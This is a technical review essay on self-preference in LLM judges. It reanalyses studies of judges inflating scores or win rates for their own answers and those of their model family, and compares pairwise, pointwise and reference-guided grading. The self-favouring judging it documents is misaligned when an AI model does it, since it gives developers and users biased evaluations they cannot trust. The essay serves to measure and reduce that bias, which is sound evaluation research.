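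Comparing the judges with the baseline changes their ranking most clearly on MBPP+. Qwen2.5-3B had the highest raw rate in the rerun, 50.1%, but no excess over the baseline, while Qwen2.5-72B had the largest excess with about half that raw rate. Someone choosing a judge by the raw rate would therefore have avoided Qwen2.5-3B, which seems to guess, and kept Qwen2.5-72B, even though it favoured itself most.

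Roytburg and colleagues conclude that larger models favour themselves more, even after their correction is applied. Their choice of proxies weakens this conclusion, because few models in the pool are as strong as Qwen2.5-72B. Many of its proxies are therefore weaker and may give wrong answers that are easier to reject. The strongest judges would then show an excess even if they did not favour themselves.

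One of the team's checks suggests that this accounts for part of the trend. When the team uses only the two proxies closest to Qwen2.5-72B in accuracy, instead of all of them, that judge's average excess over the three checkable benchmarks falls from 12.8 points to 7.9. The same check reduces Qwen2.5-32B's excess from 11.6 points to 3.9, with a standard error of about the same size, so it may be zero. The largest Qwen judge probably still has some bias, but it is less certain that the bias grows with size than the main results suggest.

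### Why another study found the opposite

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models show less self-preference. They had Qwen2.5 models of different sizes compare their own AlpacaEval answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The DBG score, which is the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate the gold panel gives it, fell from 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 at 14 billion. For the base versions of Llama 3.1, it fell from 21.6 points at 8 billion parameters to 0.4 at 70 billion.

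Guessing could produce most of this pattern, because the DBG score doesn't correct for it. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the same AlpacaEval data. These are their results for judges facing Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

| Qwen2.5 judge | Probability given to its own inferior answers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8% | 3.3 |
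| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time, about what chance would give. The largest chose its own 22.3% of the time and others' about 10%. Larger judges were much better at rejecting inferior answers, but the improvement was smaller for their own. The DBG score mainly reflects the overall improvement, while the proxy baseline mainly reflects the difference between own and others' answers, so the two results are compatible. The concern about weaker proxies applies here too.

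Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The base Llama 3.1 8B had a DBG score of 25.6 points and the tuned version 0.2. The two are the same size, so parameter count isn't what lowers the score. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow a request such as "judge which response is better", and a base model that follows the request poorly may give verdicts that have little to do with quality.

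### Competent judges that favour or disfavour themselves

Yang and colleagues tested 20 models, 13 of which passed the competence check. Six of the 13 favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four disfavoured them by more than 0.08, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest competence score, 87%, and the largest bias, +0.307.

A competent judge can therefore still be unfair, but the study can't show that competence and fairness are unrelated. The scores of the 13 competent judges range only from 81% to 87%, and with 100 pairs per judge, chance alone could produce that gap. The check also gave at least one implausible result. GLM-4.5-Air scored 52%, close to guessing, although its verdicts on pairs of similar quality hardly depended on the order of the answers. A judge that guesses would not be so consistent, so something other than ability may have lowered its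 score.

A model's size and developer don't predict its bias in this study either. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both have 671 billion parameters, but the first has a bias of 0.024 and the second 0.226. A team that has tested one version of a judge can't assume that the next version will behave the same way.

The negative result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more convincing than the one for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest bias, at −0.229, and gave the same verdict in both orders on about 84% of outside pairs, twice its baseline. If it was equally consistent when judging its own answers, it chose the rival's answer in both orders in about 65% of pairs and its own in 19%, which looks like a real preference for other models' answers. Llama 3.1 8B was consistent on only about 16% of outside pairs, so its bias of −0.060 is weak evidence of its preferences.

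Yang and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 overcorrects for self-preference, but they don't test this. Another possibility is that the two models that graded the answers, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated Claude's answers more highly than Claude did. Claude would then rank many of its answers below rival answers that the graders had judged equal, because its standard of quality differs from theirs, regardless of who wrote the answers.

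A judge that disfavours itself on one kind of task may favour itself on another. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of −0.151 on these open-ended instructions but the largest excess self-preference of any judge on MMLU. Pombal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.78 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code tests as those of unrelated models, while its ratio on HealthBench was 0.93, with an interval that included 1. In the same study, Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 1.34 on code and 0.71 on HealthBench.

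### Is GPT-5 biased, or are its mistakes harder to see?

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 judges on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and it had by far the highest over-crediting ratio, 20.15. But accuracy and self-preference don't always rise together, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly as accurate, at 95%, with a ratio of only 1.78. Among the Gemma and Qwen 3 judges, the smallest model had the highest ratio on this benchmark, the reverse of the trend within Qwen2.5 on MATH500.

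To test whether difficulty explains such ratios, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them, then recalculated the ratios within each group. If difficulty explained the whole effect, every ratio would be close to 1.

| Judge | All programs | Hardest to judge (50–60% accuracy) | 60–70% accuracy | 70–80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 13.74 | 14.66 | 7.36 |
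| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.13 | 1.98 | 3.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.33 | 2.06 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.25 |

GPT-5's ratio falls in every difficulty group but stays far above 1, so difficulty explains only part of the ratio. The figure for the easiest group shown is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.50 to 15.55. The result agrees with the study's separate comparison of tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed.

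The same control weakens the evidence of self-preference in GPT-oss-120B. Its ratio among the hardest programs is 1.13, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.84, so that group shows no clear sign of self-preference. This result doesn't fit Pombal and colleagues' statement that every model in this test except Qwen 3 235B kept a high ratio across the groups. Much of GPT-oss-120B's overall ratio may come from a larger share of its failures being among programs that are hard for any judge.

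On HealthBench, the smallest judge, Gemma 3 4B, raised its own score the most. After adjusting for each judge's average leniency, the increase was 10.9 points out of 100 for Gemma 3 4B and 4.6 for GPT-5. GPT-5's self-preference could still matter more in practice, because people are more likely to use GPT-5 as a judge and to compare it with models whose scores are close.

All the judges in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and the clearest trends with size come from the Qwen2.5 models of 2024. The results don't show whether these trends hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

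### Family preference

A developer might try to avoid self-preference by judging with a different model from the same family. Awuni and colleagues tested how much favouritism would remain. Their study appeared in September 2026 but used models from 2024, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. A judge from each family compared every pairing of the four families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts.

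The analysis separates the strength of a family's answers from the favouritism of its judge. Let P(j, c) be the average share of the vote that judge family j gives to candidate family c. The team writes it as

P(j, c) = μ + aⱼ + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall average, aⱼ is the judge's general level, b_c is the strength of the candidate family, and γ_jc is the extra support that this judge gives this candidate. For a family f, γ_ff is the favouritism. The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three:

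Comparison within one judge = 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)

The strength b_f is still in the result, so a strong family looks biased. The alternative compares the support that family f gets from its own judge with the support it gets from the other three judges:

Comparison within one candidate family = 4/3 × γ_ff

The strength cancels because all four judges assess the same answers. The factor is 4/3 because the γ terms sum to zero across the four judges, so the average for the other three is −γ_ff/3.

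The first measure gives Qwen a bias of 16.0 points and Yi −0.4. Strength adds 8.4 points to Qwen's figure and takes 8.0 from Yi's. Without it, both families have the same favouritism, 7.6 points:

| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Favouritism (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
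| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Judges' preference for their own family doesn't follow the family's ability here. Gemma shows the most favouritism, although its answers were the third strongest, and Yi, the weakest family, shows as much as Qwen, the strongest.

The effect of a shared family also remained after controlling for quality, answer length and similarity of style. Its coefficient, on the log-odds scale, was 0.270 before these controls and 0.301 after them. Controlling for human choices didn't remove the effect either. Two annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and on the pairs the team could match to the judges' verdicts, adding the human choice only changed the coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382.

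These controls make it unlikely that better answers explain the result, but they can't distinguish bias towards a model family from shared criteria for a good answer. A Gemma judge may prefer Gemma answers because similar training led both models to favour the same kind of answer. The earlier finding that predictable wording accounts for 61% of the coefficient fits that explanation. The judges were also fairly poor, agreeing with the human consensus only 57.1% of the time, so the size of the effect may be different for better judges.

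Pombal and colleagues measured family preference in rubric grading. Their family ratio is the rate at which a judge over-credits other models in its family, divided by the rate at which it over-credits unrelated models. They report that the family results on IFEval and LiveCodeBench resemble those for self-preference, and that a judge can be more than 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the answer is its own or a relative's.

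On HealthBench, they also describe Gemma judges as overrating other Gemma models, but comparing different judges of the same model shows this clearly only for Gemma 3 4B as a judge. It raised the scores of the two larger Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points, while no judge from another family raised either by more than 0.7. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma judges raised the score of Gemma 3 4B by 3.1 and 4.4 points, similar to the increases of 3.2 to 4.9 points from both Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges.

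## Pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring

The same self-preference can look very strong in pairwise comparison and barely visible in pointwise scoring. This is partly because pairwise results are counted in wins and pointwise results in points. The rest of the difference depends on what the judge can see when it decides.

A rival answer can reduce self-preference by supplying information. Suppose Birch scores its own February answer, "29, because every fourth year is a leap year," in isolation. Nothing in the prompt contradicts the mistaken rule, so Birch may well give the answer a 9. If the prompt also includes Alder's answer, with the correct rule for century years, Birch may detect the mistake. A rival answer can also increase self-preference, because models identify their own writing more easily when they have another text to compare it with.

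### How close contests magnify a small bonus

Suppose a judge adds a fixed bonus b to the quality of its own answer. The true differences in quality between its answers and its rivals' follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so neither side is better overall. The judge picks its own answer whenever the true difference plus the bonus is above zero. The probability of that is

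P(own answer wins) = Φ(b/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table uses a bonus of 0.3 points. In its middle rows, the judge may also call a tie, and does so whenever the gap it perceives is smaller than 0.5 points.

| | Varied answers (σ = 1) | Similar answers (σ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer wins, no ties allowed | 62% | 93% |
| Own wins / ties / losses, ties allowed | 42% / 37% / 21% | 16% / 84% / 0% |
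| Win rate with each tie as half a win | 60% | 58% |
| Rise in the judge's average score for itself | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An unbiased judge would have a win rate of 50% in every case. With a forced choice, the same bonus adds 12 percentage points to the win rate when the answers vary a lot and 43 when they are nearly equal. Allowing ties removes most of this difference, because the bonus is too small to move most answers out of the range counted as a tie. The bonus raises the average score by 0.3 in both columns.

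Turning pointwise scores into wins also magnifies a small bias. If a judge gives its own answer 0.3 extra points, that answer will outscore a similar rival 93% of the time. So a study that compares a pairwise win rate with a pointwise average shows little about which format makes judges more biased unless it converts both into the same unit.

Random error complicates even that comparison. Suppose each pointwise score carries its own error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge's win rate against similar answers then falls from 93% to 66%, although the bonus hasn't changed. A noisy scoring method can therefore look fairer than a steady one.

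In Yang and colleagues' equal-quality test, judges must choose between two answers whose grades differ by at most 0.25 points out of 10. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest bias. If it was as consistent on its own answers as on other models', it chose its own answer in about 81% of pairs, counting split verdicts as half. If the true quality differences within the pairs had a standard deviation of 0.25 points, a bonus of about 0.22 points for its own answers would be enough to produce that rate. A high win rate can therefore come from a modest preference, though the bonus would have to be larger if the judge's assessments of quality were noisier.

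### The same judges in different formats

Pombal and colleagues made the most direct comparison. On the IFEval prompts, they had the same judges compare answers in pairs, score answers separately, and mark individual criteria as met or not. The judges saw the same criteria in every format. For each format, the team turned the results into wins, ties and losses. They then measured how often a judge gave an answer a tie or a win in comparisons it should have lost, and used those rates to calculate the judge's over-crediting ratio.

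Pairwise comparison produced clearly more self-preference than the other formats, which were similar to each other. Every result was recorded as a win, a tie or a loss, so the gap can't be due to comparing averages with win rates. Pombal and colleagues suggest that direct comparison with another answer makes it easier for a judge to identify and favour its own. This fits their finding that self-recognition is associated with leniency, but they didn't test whether recognition was higher in the pairwise format.

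To save money, the team left GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 out of the pairwise and pointwise runs, so the format comparison covers only the nine open-weight judges. All 12 judges marked criteria one at a time. In that format, GPT-5 had the highest ratio for whole answers, 1.66 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.35), while the open-weight judges ranged from 1.01 to 1.20. The study therefore can't show how much the format matters for GPT-5, the judge with the strongest sign of bias.

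The pointwise score in this experiment also differed from the usual mark out of 10, because the judge reported the fraction of listed criteria that an answer met, such as "2/3". IFEval has 834 criteria for 541 prompts, about 1.5 each, so many answers could only score 0/1 or 1/1. The result therefore supports using a short checklist rather than pairwise comparison, but it is weaker evidence about open-ended scores for overall quality.

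The ratio may exaggerate the gap between formats. When Gemma 3 4B marked criteria one at a time, it passed 95.8% of those that unrelated models had failed. Even if it had passed every criterion that its own answers failed, its ratio would have been only 1.04. Eight of the nine judges passed more than 60% of unrelated models' failures, which caps their ratios at about 1.6 or lower. The ratios for whole answers probably have a similar limit. If the judges were less lenient towards other models in pairwise comparison, their ratios could have been higher there even with the same amount of favouritism.

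Most of the errors in the one-at-a-time format were also mild. When a judge overrated its own losing answer, it turned the loss into a tie in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the judge, and into a win in the rest. Usually the judge had missed a criterion that its answer failed, so the two answers scored the same. A similar breakdown for pairwise verdicts would show whether judges give their own losing answers more outright wins when they compare two answers directly, which would distort a ranking more than ties do.

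### Confident wording and the missing ties

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a large difference between the formats in a related weakness, the tendency of judges to be swayed by features irrelevant to the criterion they are meant to apply. The four judges were small and large versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. None of them had written the answers, so the study measures distraction, not self-preference.

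In the main experiment, each judge first chose between two existing answers to an MT-Bench question. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, under instructions to leave the facts alone, mistakes included. When the judge compared the pair again, it switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases. When it scored the answers separately on a scale from 1 to 7, the order of the scores switched in about 9%. The gap was similar for all four judges:

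| Judge | Pairwise verdicts that flipped | Pointwise orderings that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

Some flips may have been justified, because an answer rewritten in a more expert style may be better, and MT-Bench answers can't be checked automatically. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with formatting instructions that a program could verify, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Both answers in a pair followed every instruction, so the right verdict was a tie. In pairwise comparison, the judges could declare a tie but did so in only 2.4% to 7.3% of cases. When they scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases.

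This is the tie effect from the bell-curve example. On a coarse scale, a judge's slight preference for confident prose often isn't enough to move an answer to the next score, but in a pairwise comparison the same preference decides the winner if the judge avoids ties. A further test gives evidence against another explanation for matching scores, that the judge pays little attention to either answer. The team paired an answer that followed all three instructions with one that broke some of them and sounded more assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply when the worse answer broke one or two instructions, while pointwise accuracy barely changed, so the pointwise scores reflected differences in quality rather than tone.

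The distraction was enough to change a ranking. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and recalculated every model's Elo rating, which is based on results against the other models. The three models climbed considerably when the ratings came from pairwise verdicts, but ratings moved less when they came from pointwise scores converted into wins and losses.

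Self-preference could work the same way. If a judge favours assertive writing and also writes assertively, pairwise comparison will give that shared style more influence over the result than pointwise scoring will. But the study doesn't show how often judges' own answers have the features they favour, so its 35% and 9% figures don't estimate self-preference in the two formats.

### Self-preference without a rival

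A judge can also favour itself when it sees only one answer at a time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts and then score all 5,364 answers on six dimensions, including completeness and faithfulness. Most dimensions had a five-point scale, while correctness had three points and helpfulness seven. Three trained people rated each answer on the same scales.

To separate self-preference from leniency and quality, the team fitted a regression, which estimates several influences on a score at the same time:

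judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ·S + γⱼ·own + λ·family + η + ε

Here S is the average human score for the answer, δⱼ is the general leniency of judge j, and βⱼ measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if it didn't, so γⱼ is the bonus judge j gives its own answers. λ is the bonus for answers by other models in the judge's family. The remaining terms are a constant (α), an adjustment for the dimension (η) and the error (ε).

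In a simplified example from the paper, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each on a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. It is stricter than the human raters in general but still favours itself.

In the real data, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a positive bonus. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down. The bonuses were around 0.02 on the same scale from 0 to 1, roughly what a judge would add by raising one in ten of its own answers by one step on a five-point scale. But most models' average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so 0.02 is enough to determine whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks higher. Scores this close to the maximum may also hide some favouritism, because an answer that already deserves full marks can't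 receive a bonus.

The human scores are the weak point of this method. All three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Noise in S makes the regression underestimate the effect of quality, and γ can then include some of that effect. Suppose a judge with no bias writes answers that are 0.04 better than the rest, and half the variation in human scores within each group of answers is noise. The regression would then estimate a bonus of about 0.02, as large as those in the study. This error would make strong models seem to favour themselves and weak ones seem to mark themselves down, which is partly what Spiliopoulou and colleagues found.

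Two results suggest this isn't the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models in the study, also gave its own answers a bonus. The pattern also stayed broadly the same when the team replaced the human scores with average scores from models outside the judge's family. Those averages are probably less noisy, though the models could share preferences that people don't have. Controlling for answer length made almost no difference either.

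A pointwise bonus is easier to correct than a pairwise one. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bonus from the scores a judge gives its own answers, which works when new answers resemble those used for the estimate. A pairwise win rate has no equivalent fixed correction because, as the bell-curve example shows, the same bonus might have added 12 points or 43, depending on how similar the answers were.

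### Misleading scales

Differences between scores can be badly misleading if they aren't corrected for leniency and quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports the raw gap between the average score each of ten judges gave its own selections of story constraints and the average it gave other models' selections. The gaps ran from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and five of the ten were statistically significant. Self-preference disappeared from these same blind judgements once the researchers controlled for quality and leniency.

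A gap near zero can also mislead, because a judge that hardly distinguishes between answers has little opportunity to show that it favours its own. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 had gaps of only +0.04 and −0.08 in that experiment, but both put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores on every dimension.

A judge can also inflate its own scores and still lose most comparisons, so its wins alone can hide self-preference. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 122B raised its own scores more than any other judge except Gemini Flash, yet it still ranked its own answers below most competitors'. Its answers were so far behind that the extra points seldom lifted them past a rival's. The bell-curve formula gives a similar result. If a judge's answers are 0.8 points worse than its rivals' on average, with σ = 1, a bonus of 0.3 raises its win rate from 21% to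 31%, which is still below half.

Ansari and colleagues rely mainly on rankings, which have their own weakness: how a judge orders two answers can depend on what else is in the list. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one of them with a fourth. The other two answers switched order in 7.1% to 17.0% of cases, depending on the model's size and where those two appeared.

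### When a judge's scores contradict its choices

A judge may give one answer a higher score than another but not choose it in a direct comparison, which suggests that the two formats don't measure the same judgement. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how well the formats agree in *TrustJudge*, using about 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 and also compared each pair in both orders. Scores conflicted with choices in 28.0% of pairs for GPT-4o, 23.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and 36.7% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

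Many of these conflicts are mild. The count includes pairs in which the scores were equal but the direct comparison had a winner. A judge that would score two answers 4.2 and 3.8 on a finer scale may give both a 4 and still pick the first in a direct comparison, and those verdicts are consistent. The count also includes pairs with different scores in which the direct comparison ended in a tie. The team recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order of the answers, so some of these conflicts come from position bias.

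Wang and colleagues reduced the rounding problem by giving the judge a 100-point scale and by replacing its single most likely score with an average weighted by probability. A judge that assigns a 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5 then gives a 4.4. For Llama 3.1 70B, the finer scale alone reduced conflicts from 23.3% to 17.9%, the weighting alone to 17.1%, and the two together to 14.9%. GPT-4o improved less, from 28.0% to 22.6%. Conflicts remained in both models, so rounding is only part of the reason the formats disagree.

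Finer scores also make self-preference easier to detect. Suppose a judge assigns 20% probability to a score of 5 and 80% to a score of 4, but 45% and 55% when the answer is its own. The most likely score is 4 in both cases, so whole-number scores show no bias, but the probability-weighted average rises from 4.20 to 4.45.

The same study tried to remove ties from pairwise comparison because they caused most of the apparent contradictions between verdicts. A judge might call A and B equal, call B and C equal, and then prefer A to C. Wang and colleagues count this as an inconsistency, but a sensible judge would give these verdicts if the answers were worth 4.8, 4.4 and 4.0 and the judge ignored gaps below 0.5.

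Their most effective remedy adds up the judge's probabilities from both orders and picks the most likely outcome. For GPT-4o, the share of five-answer groups with at least one contradiction fell from 24.3% to 6.0%. But this can turn a slight preference into a win. Suppose Birch gives its own answer a probability of 60% when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, and the rival gets the rest. Under the usual rule, the result is a tie because the two orders produce different winners. Under the new rule, Birch wins by 105 to 95, so its measured self-preference rises even though its verdicts haven't changed.

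Wang and colleagues didn't test self-preference, and consistency is a poor measure of fairness. A judge that always scored its own answer higher and always chose it in pairs would be consistent but biased.

### Choosing on five dimensions

One result seems to contradict the evidence against pairwise comparison. Yang and colleagues report that replacing pointwise scores with pairwise choices on five dimensions (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. They reason that an overall impression, such as a familiar layout, can raise all of an answer's scores at once. A judge that has to choose the more accurate answer, and then the clearer one, should be less likely to base every choice on one impression.

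The experiment doesn't appear to have tested a change of format, because both versions seem to have been pairwise. The paper describes the baseline as scoring each answer separately from 0 to 10 on the five dimensions, but the baseline prompt it refers to has the judge choose the better of two answers, A or B. The four judges' baseline biases, from 0.152 to 0.307, are also identical to their results in the main pairwise experiment. The description fits the prompt that the two grading models used to match answers for quality, so the paper may describe the wrong prompt.

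The division into five dimensions was also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes a majority vote over five separate choices, but the prompt tells the judge to consider each dimension, then decide on "overall quality" and output a single letter with no explanation. The judge never reports the five choices, so there are no votes to count, and the division changed only how the judge was told to think.

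The new prompt also tells the judge that the structured approach reduces cognitive bias and makes the comparison more objective. This reminder may have an effect by itself, as a similar instruction did in the résumé experiments. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues would need to test a prompt that mentions bias but not the five dimensions.

The average also depends heavily on one judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. If 31.5% is the average of the four percentage reductions, bias in the other three judges (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models) fell by about 19% on average. If it is the fall in the judges' average bias, the combined bias of the other three fell by only about 10%. The team tested the four judges with the largest positive bias, so the results don't show whether the prompt would help a mildly biased judge, or whether it would make a judge that already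 underrates its own answers do so even more.

A lower bias score could also come from less stable verdicts, since the measure counts only choices that stay the same when the order of the answers is swapped. If the new prompt made 30% of the previously stable verdicts depend on the order, the judge's rate for its own answers and the baseline rate would both fall by 30%. The difference between them would also fall by 30%, even though the judge would be no fairer. Yang and colleagues found that the judges could still pick the better of two clearly unequal answers, but order effects may still have increased on close pairs, which determine the bias score.

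## Reference answers

A reference answer gives a judge knowledge it lacks, which changing the format doesn't do. If Birch has learned that every fourth year is a leap year, it can misjudge the February question in either format. With a reference, the judge only has to check whether an answer matches it, which is usually easier than solving the problem.

A reference answer should help most on questions the judge would get wrong. Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict 95% of the time with a correct reference, but without one only 90% of the time on questions it can solve and 55% on questions it can't. The reference then adds 5 percentage points on the first group and 40 on the second. On checkable tasks, harmful self-preference can arise only when the judge's own answer is wrong, so a reference should help most where that bias occurs.

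Suppose Birch marks its own answer, "29, because every fourth year is a leap year." Without a reference, it applies the same rule it used to write the answer, finds no mistake and marks it correct. With the correct reference, "28. A century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it," Birch can compare 29 with 28 and mark its answer wrong, even though it couldn't have solved the problem itself.

If Birch writes the reference, it will probably write "29" again. The prompt then presents this mistake as the correct answer, so Birch passes its own answer and fails Alder's correct "28". This may be worse than having no reference, because Alder's explanation might otherwise have led Birch to the right rule.

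A reference written by another model can contain that model's mistakes, and a judge from the same family may share them. People can prevent this by writing the reference themselves or checking one that a model wrote.

### Early reference-guided judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes misjudged answers to mathematics questions it could solve, because the answers in the prompt misled it. They had GPT-4 solve each question separately, then added its solution to the judging prompt as a reference. In a test of ten questions, with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with its own reference. Two other models had written the answers, so the test measured accuracy, not self-preference.

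A self-written reference can help in this situation because the judge already has the necessary knowledge. But GPT-4 couldn't solve every question in MT-Bench. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed the benchmark's GPT-4 references for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. For the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), GPT-4's reference has a sign error and gives 0 instead of 3. A judge that followed this reference would fail every model that solved the problem and pass any model that made GPT-4's mistake.

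In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) looked for self-preference. Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B answered 100 questions from each of three sets. Each model then marked all three models' answers as true or false, using the reference answers that came with the questions. Three graduate students marked the same answers. Badshah and Sajjad found no significant self-preference and attributed this to the reference answers.

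The study never ran the judges without references, so it can't show that the references made the difference, though its agreement figures fit the conclusion. The average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between a judge and the students was 0.79 for the judge's own answers and 0.80 for the other models' answers. But kappa doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors, so a judge that passes its own bad answers can have the same kappa as one that fails its own good answers.

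Judges can also match answers to the reference too literally. When one model quoted Neil Armstrong's words on the moon as "one small step for man", the students accepted the answer, but the judges rejected it for leaving out the "a" before "man".

### The questions a judge can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues ran the most thorough test of reference answers. Nine financial analysts helped build BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions in 80 two-part conversations. One question is about how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. Each question and its reference took about an hour to write, clean and verify. The team added the 40 MT-Bench questions, with corrected references.

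Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Each answer received three annotations for correctness, and any mistake made the answer wrong. After dropping the 14% of answers without a clear consensus, the team had 1,036 answers for pointwise judging and 604 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The team also used five of the six models as judges, leaving out Gemma 2 2B because it often failed to give a verdict in the required form.

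The table shows the average kappa between the five judges and the human verdicts, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, judge had answered correctly | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Pairwise, judge had answered wrongly | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Pointwise, judge had answered correctly | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
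| Pointwise, judge had answered wrongly | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Human-written references raised agreement by about 0.2 on questions the judge had answered correctly and by about 0.55 on those it had got wrong. For example, on pairs from questions GPT-4o had failed, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own reference and 0.83 with a human-written one.

Questions that a judge gets wrong tend to be harder in general, which could explain part of the gap between the rows. But difficulty can't explain the differences within a row, because the questions are the same and only the reference changes.

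A good reference can also matter more than a strong judge. When the models judged all the answers pointwise, Qwen2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 using human-written references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without references.

These figures may overstate how well the judges recognised correct answers. The annotators were told to grade by the same references, even if they noticed an error. A judge with the human-written reference therefore used the same standard as the people whose verdicts it had to match, and a flawed reference would have misled both.

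Expert checking doesn't remove every error. One BFF-Bench reference divides $183,160,000 by $550,750,000 and gives 33.24%, but the correct result is 33.26%. The error is harmless because both figures round to 33%.

### Correctness or authorship

Human-written references might work because they are correct or because people write them differently. To find out which, Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges GPT-4o's answers as references, using only questions it had answered correctly. They also tried references from unrelated questions and human references edited to give a wrong result.

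| Reference | Kappa with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's, verified by people | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The intervals for human-written and verified GPT-4o references overlap, so most of the benefit seems to come from the references being correct. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can check a model's references instead of writing their own, which should save much of the work.

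A wrong reference was worse than none, mainly because judges marked correct answers wrong when they disagreed with it. This may not be poor judging, since the prompt said the reference was always correct, and a judge that followed the prompt would have marked nearly every correct answer wrong.

### The effect on self-preference

Most of *No Free Labels* concerns accuracy, but it also measures self-preference in pointwise judging. Krumdick and colleagues compared how often judges passed wrong answers and failed correct ones when grading their own answers and when grading other models'. A judge that favours itself should pass more of its own wrong answers and fail fewer of its own correct ones.

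On average, judges passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, whatever reference they had. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference or had written its own. Human-written references reduced both kinds of error and narrowed the gap, but didn't close it.

Much of that gap may come from which questions the judge can solve, rather than from favouritism. A judge's own wrong answers all come from questions it failed, while other models' wrong answers include some from questions it can solve. Suppose a judge without a reference accepts 10% of wrong answers to questions it can solve and 60% of wrong answers to questions it can't, whoever wrote them. It will accept 60% of its own wrong answers. If half of the other models' wrong answers come from questions it can solve, it will accept only 35% of theirs. The 25-point gap looks like self-preference,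 although authorship has no effect on the judge's verdicts.

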